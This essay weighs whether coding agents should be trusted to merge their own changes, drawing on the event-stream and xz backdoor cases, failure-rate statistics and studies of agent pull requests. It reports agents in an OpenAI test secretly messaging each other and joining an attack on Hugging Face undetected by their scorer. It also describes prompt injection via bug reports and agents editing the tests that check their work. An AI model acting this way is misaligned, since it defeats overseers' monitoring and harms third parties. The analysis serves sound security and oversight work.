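Vercel, a web company, uses a team of agents on its AI SDK, an open-source toolkit with more than 20 million downloads a week. One agent reproduces a reported bug, another writes a fix and a third reviews it. In late June 2026 the project had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. Four weeks after the agents started, they were writing 25% to 35% of the project's merged pull requests.

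Maintainers normally still merge the changes that coding agents propose. MacManus describes a typical arrangement in which agents investigate, write and review a change, then hand it back to a human. Vercel, however, allows some unreviewed merges in a repository for the company's own code.

Lars Grammel, an engineer at Vercel, argues for trusting the project's own agents over those of strangers. If an agent has a specific prompt and has often fixed a certain kind of bug, the team can come to trust "that particular agent configuration". Vercel chose the configuration, can look up its results, and can correct it or switch it off. With a stranger's agent, a maintainer usually sees only an account name. The model or instructions behind it could change at any time, and the account's earlier successes would then be a poor guide to its next pull request.

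An outside contributor's agent also has less to offer than it once did. Maintainers can run the same tools, as Lamb (2026) points out in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, so a contributor who only passes messages between a reviewer and an agent adds work and no value. Outsiders can still supply knowledge of problems that the maintainers have not encountered.

Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests*, propose building the whole process around that knowledge. An outsider could still write and test a change with an agent, but the project would treat the code as evidence of what the outsider needs. A person would confirm a summary of the problem and the evidence, and the project's own agent would then write new code under the project's rules. Maintainers would decide first whether they wanted the change and later whether to merge the new code. Zhang and Sun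 have tried the idea only in a small simulation based on seven already-merged pull requests, and they expect it to be too much trouble for small fixes.

LLVM's policy justifies the time its maintainers spend on newcomers on the grounds that some newcomers become maintainers. A project that refuses outside code and sends every outside programmer to a discussion page will have to find its next maintainers some other way. Until it does, fewer people will understand the code well enough to judge what the agents write.

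A project that runs its own agent still has to deal with strangers. An agent that sorts bug reports reads text from outsiders, who can include instructions meant for the agent to follow, an attack called prompt injection. Scientific Python calls this a big problem for automated systems that process issues, and advises people to review what an agent does with outside material. Even an agent with a familiar configuration and a good record on a certain kind of bug can therefore act on instructions from someone the maintainers have never met.

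## How trusted contributors abused their position in event-stream and xz

Open-source projects were giving strangers permission to change their code long before contributors used AI agents. In 2018, a volunteer who had just taken over event-stream, a JavaScript package, used that position to attack a bitcoin wallet. In 2024, a maintainer of xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems depend on, added a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to take control of a computer. Both already had permission to publish, so neither had to break into anyone's account.

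Attackers also get that permission by stealing a maintainer's password or publishing token. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 12 thefts of this kind on npm and PyPI between 2018 and 2026. The study left out attacks by genuine maintainers, so it can't show how rare those are. Two-factor authentication helps against theft, but it doesn't stop people from abusing permission a project gave them.

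### Event-stream: publishing rights for the asking

Event-stream helps programs handle data piece by piece as it arrives. Dominic Tarr wrote it in about 2011 and soon moved on to newer packages of his own. It became popular only later, after the build tool Gulp started using it. By 2018, 3,931 other packages used it, according to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018). Tarr had 422 packages on npm and hadn't added a feature to event-stream in five years. He describes his maintenance as "basically ignoring it" in Changelog's podcast interview *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise*.

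At the start of September 2018, someone using the name right9ctrl emailed Tarr, said event-stream had been useful, and offered to spend a few hours a week on it. Nobody had offered before, and Tarr accepted at once. He let right9ctrl publish the package on npm and tried to transfer the GitHub repository as well. GitHub blocked the transfer because right9ctrl already had a copy under the same name, as Wayne explains in *STAMPing on event-stream*, so Tarr made right9ctrl an administrator of the original. After a single email, right9ctrl had all five powers, from proposing changes to publishing releases.

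Tarr gave his reasons for giving right9ctrl publishing rights in *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018). He had shared publishing rights before, as npm programmers had done since the early days. He no longer used the package and got nothing from maintaining it, and right9ctrl seemed to be trying to help.

Tarr probably had almost no track record to go on when he handed event-stream to right9ctrl, though accounts differ. Snyk, which pieced together the order of events from GitHub, npm and Google's cache, puts right9ctrl's first changes after the handover. These were a routine dependency upgrade and some usage examples on September 4 and 5, followed by a release. Tarr mentions only the email, and npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) refers to "a new maintainer" without mentioning earlier work. CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source projects, describes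 in *The event-stream vulnerability* a "series of meaningful contributions" that won Tarr's trust before the handover. But CNCF also dates the later malicious step five days earlier than npm and Snyk do, so its chronology is probably muddled.

The small changes afterwards still helped right9ctrl. Within weeks, Tarr decided to get rid of more than 300 packages he no longer used, and he removed himself from those that already had another publisher. Event-stream seemed to have an active and legitimate maintainer by then, so he gave up his access to it, and right9ctrl's position no longer depended on anyone.

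On September 9, right9ctrl released event-stream 3.3.6, which added a dependency on a little-known package called flatmap-stream. Flatmap-stream was harmless at the time. On October 5, a new version of it came out containing malicious code, and new installations of event-stream 3.3.6 began to fetch it. The code targeted one program, the bitcoin wallet Copay, and accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Copay confirmed to npm that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 of its app had gone out with the code in them, so Tarr's statement to Changelog that the attack failed completely seems too confident. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) calls the amount stolen unclear.

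### What a reviewer would have seen

If event-stream had required a second person to approve the September 9 change, that person would have found no malicious code, because there was none yet. They could have asked why the package needed a new dependency from an unknown author, but there was a decent answer. A user had asked for the feature in 2015, and Tarr had replied that he would accept a contribution. Merging the change let whoever published flatmap-stream send code to event-stream's users later, without another merge at event-stream.

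A check on publishing would have had a better chance of catching the attack. CNCF found that the flatmap-stream package on npm contained code that was missing from its public repository, and npm did not require the two to match. Tarr suggests a tool that would rebuild every package from its public source and compare the result with what npm delivers. He acknowledges that the attacker could have put the code in the public repository too, and perhaps nobody would have noticed.

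The victims were in no position to check the code. Copay used event-stream indirectly, through a chain of two other packages, and Wayne counts about 2,700 packages in Copay's dependencies, run by very roughly 1,700 people. Each project in such a chain can assume that another has checked the code. The update from 3.3.5 to 3.3.6 was also numbered as a patch, the kind of update that projects most readily let a bot merge.

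npm considered a rule aimed at handovers. In npm's *The security risks of changing package owners*, the company proposed that a change of maintainer should count as a breaking change, so that the new maintainer could publish only under a new major version number. The rule would probably have protected Copay. The package just above event-stream in Copay's chain accepted only versions beginning with 3.3, and right9ctrl would have had to start at 4.0.0. But npm could not say exactly when a package changes hands. If adding one helper counted, then a helper's urgent security fix would look like a breaking change and many users would not install it. Projects might also avoid adding maintainers at all.

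An error by the attacker exposed the attack. The malicious code used an outdated encryption function, which triggered a warning in nodemon, a programming tool that relied on event-stream. A developer reported the warning on October 29. Others investigated, and on November 20 one of them identified the malicious code, 46 days after its release. They turned to Tarr, but he had given up his access and could not withdraw the version. He told Changelog that he would otherwise have done so.

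npm removed the packages on November 26. It says its security team heard about them that morning, while Wayne finds that people had written to npm's support address by November 22 at the latest. Both can be true, since Wayne also found that npm's instructions for reporting a malicious package contradicted each other.

### xz: two years of useful work

Lasse Collin had maintained xz since 2009, mostly alone and without pay. On October 29, 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first patch, which added a small settings file for code editors, according to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). More patches followed, and Collin merged the first of them in February 2022. Over two years, Jia Tan wrote hundreds of changes to xz and contributed to other projects.

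Nearly all of Jia Tan's work was genuine. After the attack, Collin reviewed Jia Tan's changes since December 2022 and published his notes on the website of his Tukaani project. Most entries read only "OK". In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) count eight malicious changes in the whole period and find that Jia Tan contributed more documentation and translation than code. Such work carries little risk and attracts little scrutiny, but it keeps a contributor visible. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code, and did it reasonably well.

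Collin reviewed these changes, and he knew Jia Tan's work better than most maintainers know a contributor's. In his notes, he describes fixing a memory leak in one of Jia Tan's tests, reversing a change he disliked and delaying another until he was ready to allow it.

Jia Tan gained permissions in steps. In June 2022, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". On December 30, Jia Tan merged a batch of changes directly, the first public sign that they had permission to do so. Cox dates Jia Tan's first release to March 18, 2023, although Przymus and Durieux put it in December 2022. Two days after the March release, Jia Tan changed the settings of Google's automated bug-finding service for open-source software so that they would receive its reports on xz, which could include some of the earliest warnings that something was wrong.

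### Strangers who wanted a new maintainer

Accounts that may have been fake helped Jia Tan get promoted. In April 2022, an account named Jigar Kumar began to complain on the project's mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches still hadn't been merged. Collin had already merged four others. In May, an account named Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version of xz still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for being slow and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer.

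Collin answered on June 8 that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. He added that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Two weeks later, Ens said Collin should know his own limits and pass part of the work to someone else. The next day Kumar asked Jia Tan, "Why can't you commit this yourself?" A week after that, Collin told the list that a change of maintainership was under way.

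These accounts were probably fakes. Cox, citing the journalist Brian Krebs, reports that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in data breaches. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* adds that the messages from Kumar, Ens and Jia Tan had similar mistakes in English. Nobody has proved who was behind them, though. Securelist also considers that Jia Tan may have been a genuine contributor whom others manipulated in early 2024, and that Kumar and Ens may just have been rude. The malicious changes came at hours when Jia Tan did not normally work, which could mean that a second person was using the account or that Jia Tan was in a hurry. The XZ Utils authors file names Jia Tan "and the team behind him" as responsible.

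If Jia Tan did start out honest, Collin read the evidence correctly when he promoted them. A longer trial period would have revealed no wrongdoing, because there was none until 2024.

The tactic reappeared in March 2024, after the backdoor was in place. Accounts with no other history urged Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the newest xz. When a Debian contributor objected that only the package's maintainer should make such a large update, one of the accounts asked for an end to the "policy debate" so that the fix could go in. Debian updated xz on March 27.

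A tired person working alone is badly placed to resist this. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, did better when it received a series of similar emails under different names. The senders wanted an urgent update to a popular project to fix security problems they did not specify, and asked to become its maintainers despite having done little for it. The foundation had a council to read the emails and a security policy to apply. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) reports that nobody got access. The alert's list of warning signs includes praise for one unknown person from other unknown people, and messages that make a maintainer feel inadequate.

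Kumar complained that xz had a queue of waiting patches and needed somebody else who could merge them. The AI agent Bob asked for merge rights for much the same reason. Bob's queue was presumably real, and Collin's more or less was too. But a long queue is only evidence that a project needs help, and it doesn't show whether whoever offers that help can be trusted.

### A release that did not match the code

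On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan merged binary test files into xz that contained most of the backdoor. Compression tools are tested on odd and damaged files, so xz already had plenty, and nobody can review such a file by reading it. The next day Jia Tan released version 5.6.0. Linux distributions build xz from a release archive, which the maintainer prepares separately from the repository, and this one included an altered build script that activated the backdoor. Collin, writing as Larhzu in *xz backdoor*, confirms that Jia Tan made and signed the archives for both affected versions. He adds that the trigger was never in the repository and that the files there are harmless without it.

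Przymus and Durieux conclude that Jia Tan abused the release role in xz. Jia Tan also used the permission to change the repository to add the binary files, so they go too far in concluding that Jia Tan does not seem to have exploited that permission. But merging alone would not have produced a working backdoor.

Two checks might have stopped the xz attack. A second reviewer could have refused binary files unless Jia Tan explained how to recreate them. Someone could also have compared the release archive with the repository, but release archives often contain extra files generated during packaging, so a simple comparison would have turned up many innocent differences. Arch Linux, another distribution, responded to the attack by building xz from the repository. Collin has since stopped including some generated files in the archives, partly for simplicity.

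A few days after the release, review also missed a tiny error in readable code that switched off one of xz's security features. Collin is listed as the committer, and Cox thinks he probably overlooked the mistake.

In early March, automated testing produced a warning when people using Red Hat's versions of Linux started to see errors from Valgrind, a tool that looks for faults in how programs use memory. As maintainer, Jia Tan was the natural person to deal with them. Jia Tan published a supposed fix, quietly changed the backdoor files to stop the errors, and released version 5.6.1. Any check that ends with a report to the maintainer can be defeated this way when the maintainer is the attacker.

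Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on PostgreSQL, found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processing power. He had also seen Valgrind errors. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he reports that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new xz and 0.3 seconds without it. He told Debian privately on March 28 and disclosed the backdoor publicly the next day. According to CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*, the bad versions had by then reached several distributions, including Fedora, Debian and openSUSE. Most of these were pre-release editions, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

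### Merging, publishing and handing over

Tarr gave away event-stream based on an email, while Collin had reviewed Jia Tan's work for more than a year before Jia Tan's first direct merge. Both newcomers could eventually merge and publish without anyone else's agreement. Collin had much better evidence that his contributor could be trusted, but it did not protect xz. These two cases are known because they went wrong, so they can't show how often such evidence misleads.

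The event-stream and xz attacks are less informative about merging than their fame suggests. Event-stream had no reviewers, and a reviewer would have seen only a harmless change. A reviewer at xz could have questioned the binary files. The clearer failure in both attacks was in publishing, since users received code that was not in the public repository. An agent that can merge but not publish would therefore hold less power than right9ctrl or Jia Tan did. GitHub's write role includes both powers, so a project has to separate them deliberately. If a project publishes automatically after every merge, an agent that can merge can in practice also publish.

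Dependabot's default three-day cooldown would have done little against either attack, because the malicious flatmap-stream was available for 52 days, and the xz backdoor for 33 days before Freund reported it. The hijacked chalk and debug packages were available for about two hours. One likely reason they were caught sooner is that a hijacked package still has an honest maintainer who can raise the alarm.

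Whoever grants a permission should keep the means to revoke it. Tarr had removed himself from event-stream, so apart from the attacker, only npm could withdraw the bad version. In xz, Collin had kept sole control of the project's main website and his own copy of its repositories. GitHub suspended his account along with Jia Tan's, but he could still cut off Jia Tan's access to the project's email and web address, and he published clean releases that May.

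Instead of handing over an old package, its author can announce that they have stopped, and anyone who wants to continue it can publish a copy under a new name and attract their own users. Ruby programmers did this when CanCan's author became inactive and others started CanCanCan. Tarr was beginning to favor this approach, and says he might have refused right9ctrl if the request had come a month later. The drawback is that users may never hear about the new package and keep installing the old one, which nobody maintains. Programmers' tools still download event-stream about 25 million times a month, according to Ecosyste.ms.

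Both attackers found a maintainer who wanted relief, and stricter rules for maintainers would not change that. Wayne argues that "you cannot fix things with discipline", because Copay's safety would then depend on well over a thousand volunteers never making a mistake. Tarr would like companies that rely on a package to help maintain it or, failing that, to pay someone who will. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam recommend that a second developer review every change, even a maintainer's, and that projects limit who can publish on npm, though they accept that this will not stop a persistent attacker. A second review also doesn't help someone who works alone, and at xz the reviewer would have been Collin, the maintainer who wanted relief.

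### Why projects promote people anyway

Many maintainers would answer that nearly everyone who stays with a project for years is honest, and that a project that stops promoting people will die when its maintainers leave. Handovers often go well. A Changelog host told Tarr that in many cases businesses had taken over packages they relied on after the original maintainers stopped using them, and argued that the system works despite occasional failures. Przymus and Durieux looked for signs that might have exposed Jia Tan earlier, such as rapid gains in expertise and an unusual amount of time spent on the project. Enthusiastic newcomers show the same signs, and treating them all as suspects would drive good people away.

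Later events at xz support the second point. The project had good reason to distrust helpers but still needed one, and a long-standing contributor became its second maintainer. Przymus and Durieux found the project more active than it had been before Jia Tan arrived. Collin was still preparing releases in March 2026, according to the XZ Utils change log.

The reply is a good argument for promoting contributors, but it does little to justify letting them act alone, which both attacks relied on. Django's Mergers have their colleagues' trust and still need someone else's approval for their own changes. A small project may not manage that for every merge, but releases are rarer, and having a second person build the release archive independently would take less work.

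Maintainers also have less reason to promote an agent than a person. Collin needed someone who could share responsibility for xz and perhaps take it over one day. An agent with merge rights may shorten the queue, but it doesn't add another person who is answerable for the code.

Automation can also make it easier to fake a human contributor's record. Jia Tan used a grammar checker and, apparently, translation software to find simple changes to contribute, and Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make this even easier. They suggest crediting automated changes to the tool, as happens with Dependabot, so that nobody builds a reputation on work a program did. The Linux kernel, however, has since dropped the line that credited AI tools.

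## What a clean track record can prove

Lasse Collin correctly judged Jia Tan's work on xz, nearly all of which was sound. His mistake, if he made one, was to treat ability as a sign of honesty. The advocates' second premise, that a good record is sound evidence about later changes, invites the same mistake because it covers both competence (making few errors) and good faith (intending no harm). A record can slowly establish competence, but it does very little to establish good faith.

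### Competence and the rule of three

Suppose a project has merged n of an agent's changes and none has turned out to be faulty. The agent's true failure rate, p, is probably above zero, since it may have been lucky. If every merge is an independent trial with the same chance of going wrong, the chance of n clean merges in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians look for the p that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time:

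(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, and the answer is called the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have had no adverse events with a procedure, provided they have done more than 30 cases.

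After 300 clean merges, the 95% upper confidence bound on an agent's failure rate is still about 1%. An agent that fails on 1% of merges would complete 300 without a failure about 4.9% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean merges. One failure in 300 merges raises the bound to about 1.6%.

Bob, the agent that merges some of its own changes, reported ten sessions with no bad merges. If each session counts as a trial, the exact formula puts the upper bound on the rate of bad sessions at 26%. People can be promoted on an even shorter record. The Kubernetes documentation team requires five pull requests for membership, which is compatible with a failure rate of 45%, so most of the reassurance has to come from the applicant's sponsors.

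Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on the kind of failure. In a project that merges 1,000 agent changes a year, it could mean ten clumsy sentences in the documentation, which hardly matters, or ten security holes. Three hundred merges with neither problem give the same 1% upper bound on the rate of each.

Most projects would also wait a very long time for 300 merges. Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, counted agents' pull requests in 2,361 popular repositories between May and July 2025. The typical repository had one or two in those three months. Projects with five or fewer contributors averaged 50, but only because a few had hundreds. The table shows how long a clean record would take to build at those rates, and at ten merges a day, which is roughly Bob's pace if every session produces a merge.

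| Clean merges | Failure rate still possible | At 10 a day | At 50 in three months | At 2 in three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1 month | 18 months | 38 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 months | 15 years | 375 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 8 years | 150 years | 3,750 years |

Agents have become much more common since the summer of 2025, so many projects would now accumulate agent merges faster than this. Even so, only a very busy project could use its own merges to show that an agent fails less often than 1 time in 1,000.

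### Using what is already known

One objection to the rule of three is that it treats every agent as a complete unknown. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that quoting the 95% bound to be safe discards information and can lead to worse decisions when they rely on that number. They recommend starting with a prior, an honest estimate based on everything known beforehand, and updating it with the record.

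In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) use the same approach to ask how anyone could show that software is safe enough for uses such as controlling an airliner. For someone who starts with no idea of the success rate, the expected chance of success after n successes in n trials is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After 300 clean merges, that is 301 ÷ 302, an expected failure rate of about 0.33%. This is lower than the 1% figure because it is a best estimate rather than an upper bound. On the same assumptions, though, the chance that the next 300 merges will all be clean is only about one half. Littlewood and Strigini similarly find that a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of lasting another 1,000.

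A more informed prior can make a clean record less impressive. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that about 4% of agents' merged changes needed a fix within 30 days. Suppose a project expects a new agent to be much like the others, and gives that expectation the weight of 50 merges, two of them faulty. After 300 clean merges, the agent's estimated fault rate is two in 350, or 0.57%, which is worse than the estimate that assumed no prior knowledge. A project could also have good reasons for optimism, such as a very simple task. But Littlewood and Strigini show that when the required failure rate is far lower than the trials could reveal, the conclusion depends almost entirely on that optimism. An observer who can test a program for only a thousand hours can't be confident that it will typically run for a million without failing unless they more or less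 believed it from the start.

### Good faith and the patient attacker

The same arithmetic gives a stranger result when applied to contributors' good faith. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 contributors, or 1 in 1,000, are attackers. Suppose also that 80% of the honest ones keep a clean record over some period and the rest make at least one bad mistake. The attackers, like Jia Tan at xz, do careful, useful work until they have the access they want, so all ten also have clean records.

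A maintainer who considers only people with spotless records chooses among 7,992 honest contributors and ten attackers. The chance that a given one of them is an attacker is 10 ÷ 8,002, or about 1 in 800, up from 1 in 1,000 before the maintainer checked the records.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result in general form:

odds of an attacker after seeing the record = odds before × (chance that an attacker has such a record ÷ chance that an honest contributor has one)

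Here the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. The increase is far too small to justify suspecting people for being careful, but the clean record has not reduced the risk. Extending the trial doesn't help. If it lasts until only half of the honest contributors are still spotless, the figure becomes 1 in 500. Real attackers also make ordinary mistakes, as Jia Tan did. If they make them as often as everyone else, the ratio is exactly 1, and the record is no evidence of good or bad faith.

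The example assumes that every attacker is patient, and advocates can fairly object that most are not. Suppose only one attacker in ten would do years of honest work first. A maintainer who insists on a long record would then be choosing from a pool with one attacker among 7,993 people, which carries one-eighth the risk of choosing at random. The rule helps because most attackers wouldn't spend years building a record. It might well have stopped right9ctrl, who obtained event-stream with a single email.

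### What happens when records become cheap

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines why newcomers should have to earn trust. It models an online community as a game with many rounds. Each round pairs members at random, and each member either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each. If a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheats get nothing. Everyone can look up the history of the name their partner is using.

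If names are permanent, members can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, which is enough to keep everybody cooperating. If members can change names freely, a cheat can take the 2 points and come back as a newcomer. Members can prevent this by treating all newcomers badly for a while, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying dues". Cheating is then no longer worthwhile, because a cheat who changes names is treated badly again. Honest newcomers suffer too, but Friedman and Resnick prove that when a few members are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no other arrangement produces substantially more cooperation.

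That is a respectable argument for trust tiers, but it applies much less to someone who plans to cheat only once. In the model, members don't know when they will leave, and Friedman and Resnick note that people who can choose when to leave may cheat just before they go. An attacker who wants one large theft has to earn trust only once and never needs the name again, so the attack is worthwhile if the prize is worth more than the effort of earning that trust.

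Coding agents make a record like Jia Tan's much less work to build. An attacker must still wait just as long, but can build records on many accounts at once. As the work decreases, more attackers can do it, and the eightfold protection in the example shrinks towards nothing.

How fast anyone can build a track record now depends mainly on maintainers' attention, because someone has to accept each change and maintainers reject nearly everything they recognise as slop. An agent that merges its own changes can lengthen its record without taking up anyone's time. A project that gave agents further permissions on the basis of these merges would therefore be relying on the evidence that is easiest to produce.

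Friedman and Resnick suggest two other ways to make a name valuable. A community can charge an entry fee, which keeps out some honest people who can't afford it. Or a trusted body can issue each person one pseudonym per community, for life, without revealing who they are. That pseudonym would have to belong to an agent's operator, since anyone can start a second copy of an agent. If a project then excluded an operator for abuse, the operator couldn't return under a new pseudonym.

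### When a record carries over

Even an honest agent's record supports predictions only if the agent still has the same model and instructions, its new tasks resemble the old ones, and people could have noticed if its earlier changes had failed.

It is hard to tell from an account name whether the same agent, working under the same instructions, produced all the work in a track record. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, explains that GitHub Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who started them. A developer's account can therefore mix that person's work with the work of several agents. Copilot's account combines pull requests started by a great many people who gave it different instructions.

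Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program is reliable only in a particular environment, and that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Agents' records lean towards certain kinds of work. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 18.8% of merged pull requests made with Claude Code involved tests, against 4.5% of people's, and that 22.1% involved documentation, against 14.0%. A hundred good documentation changes are decent evidence about the next documentation change, but poor evidence about a change to how the program checks passwords.

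Results also vary widely between projects. Russo found that differences between repositories account for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests wait for a decision, even after allowing for the agent and the kind of change. Waiting times and rejection rates both varied more between repositories for agents' pull requests than for people's. These differences are a reason to be wary of treating merges from hundreds of projects as independent trials for the next one, although they don't measure faults.

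The remaining condition, that people would notice a failure, is easy to overlook. Russo describes an internal test at OpenAI in July 2026, run with reduced safeguards, in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An automated scorer judged each agent on its own task, so an agent could score well and still have taken part. Ordinary faults can also stay hidden for a long time, as Rebatchi and colleagues found with security flaws in dependencies, so it is too early to count last month's merges as clean.

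### Does a model update reset the record?

When a company replaces the model behind a coding agent, the agent may keep its name, account and instructions, but its earlier track record is, strictly speaking, that of a different system.

Littlewood and Strigini consider repairs to ordinary software, the nearest equivalent to changing an agent's model. A repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, so engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble to be as confident as before. The old evidence still counts alongside the new. But this reasoning suits small changes whose effects engineers understand, and a new model may change how an agent handles every task.

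A new model may be better on average and still fail in some way that its predecessor never did. Advocates could answer that new models are usually better, so an update ought to improve the record. This is fair as a claim about average performance, but the rule of three concerns rare failures.

A sensible compromise is to keep the old record but give it less weight. If a project counts each merge under the old model as a tenth of a merge, 300 clean ones become 30, and the possible failure rate rises from 1% to about 10%. The tenth is arbitrary, and a project might choose a higher figure for a minor update and zero for a switch to another company's model. With a tenth, the agent needs another 270 clean merges to get back to 1%. At 50 merges in three months, that would take well over a year, by which time the model may have changed again. A project can avoid some of this by fixing the model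 version its agent uses, for as long as the provider offers it.

### Acceptance is a poor measure of safety

Most published figures about agents are acceptance rates, the share of pull requests that projects merge. Watanabe and colleagues compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in early 2025 with 567 that the same developers made without it. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code group and 91.0% of the others. Of the merged pull requests, 45.1% in the Claude Code group went through at least one revision first, compared with 41.5% in the other group. Nearly half of the revised Claude Code pull requests involved fixing a bug.

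A rejection doesn't necessarily mean the code was bad. In the same study, projects closed 64.1% of the rejected Claude Code pull requests without explanation, and several others because someone had already solved the problem differently. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, suspected that merge and rejection figures do not reliably reflect what agents can do. They found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of rejected pull requests, according to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues.

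Acceptance is an even weaker sign that the code was good, since a project can merge a change that nobody has examined. In Russo's data, more than half of agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes, and agents' pull requests were about three times as likely as people's to be merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of repositories with agent pull requests that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. But projects that skip some reviews skipped them for 69% of agents' test changes and only 25% of agents' bug fixes, so agents may have their strongest record in the work that people check least.

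Past acceptance can also make later acceptance more likely. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes meant to make programs run faster. An agent's track record and the repository's earlier merge rate explained which changes got merged better than anything in the changes themselves. Most of the tests that came with the merged fixes also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that the fixes had done anything. If maintainers merge an agent's work partly because they merged its earlier work, a high acceptance rate like Bob's partly reflects habit.

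### Reverts and later defects

What happens after a merge is better evidence. The simplest measure is how often projects revert, or undo, a change. Greptile's *Agent leaderboard* (2026) gives Codex the lowest rate of the agents it compares, 1.19 reverts per 1,000 merged pull requests. Greptile sells an AI code reviewer, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. *When AI Code Doesn't Stick* (Oukay, Begoug and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, with a reverting commit in 2.66% of 33,580 agent pull requests, ranging from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. But some of those commits may only undo an earlier step in the same pull request, so this is not the share of merged changes that projects later removed.

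Projects often repair a faulty change instead of reverting it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for bug fixes that followed an agent's merged change within 30 days and edited one of the same files, then had human judges and an AI model decide which ones repaired that change. Of 4,505 merged agent changes, 22.9% had a possible fix and 4.5% had a confirmed one. In a comparison over the same period, the confirmed rate was 3.68% for agents and 2.34% for people. Within the same repositories, an agent's change had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix, though the plausible range is wide (1.10 to 2.39). The agent that made the change also opened about 70% of the fixes, so a maintainer who counts only the faults that people repaired will underestimate the total.

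Whether a record is "clean" depends heavily on which of these measures a project uses. At Greptile's revert rate for Codex, an agent has about a 70% chance of making 300 merges without a revert. At the 4.5% rate for confirmed fixes, the chance that none of those merges needs a fix is about one in a million. An agent with no reverts in 300 merges could easily have a dozen that needed fixes.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Agents' code needed rework about as often as human code overall, but its rate of corrections was 46% higher. Agents also introduced more security weaknesses and more dependencies with known flaws.

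*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) provides contrary evidence from a much larger sample. It checked who had last changed a file before each of more than 60 million bug fixes by people. For all three agents it examined, AI changes came just before a fix less often than their share of all changes would predict. The paper states that this timing doesn't establish cause. Agents also do a lot of work on tests and documentation, where bug fixes may be less likely to follow. The two studies that traced corrections to particular changes or lines are more convincing, but the gap they found is moderate. The data in *Who Finishes the Job?* also ends in July 2025, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

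All these records also include the help agents had from people. Watanabe and colleagues' figures imply that roughly a fifth of the merged Claude Code changes had a bug fixed before the merge, and those changes counted as successes. An agent that starts merging without review loses whatever help came from reviewers. Xia and Miller found that the maintenance burden of agents' code was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of a project's changes merged without review. Projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways too, so the missing reviews may not be the whole cause. But a record earned under review is likely to overstate how well the agent will do without it.

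## How a coding agent differs from a dependency bot

The advocates' third premise is that coding agents are enough like dependency bots to earn merge rights the same way. The comparison is fairer than it first looks, because a bot that merges updates without review already lets strangers' code into a project. It fails mainly because bots and agents respond differently to obstacles. If an update breaks the tests, a bot leaves it for a person to deal with, while an agent looks for another way to finish its task.

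### What each can change

A dependency bot changes version numbers in a few known files, but a coding agent can change anything in the repository, including the tests used to check its work. The agent can also add a package the project has never used, while a bot usually just updates packages that somebody else chose.

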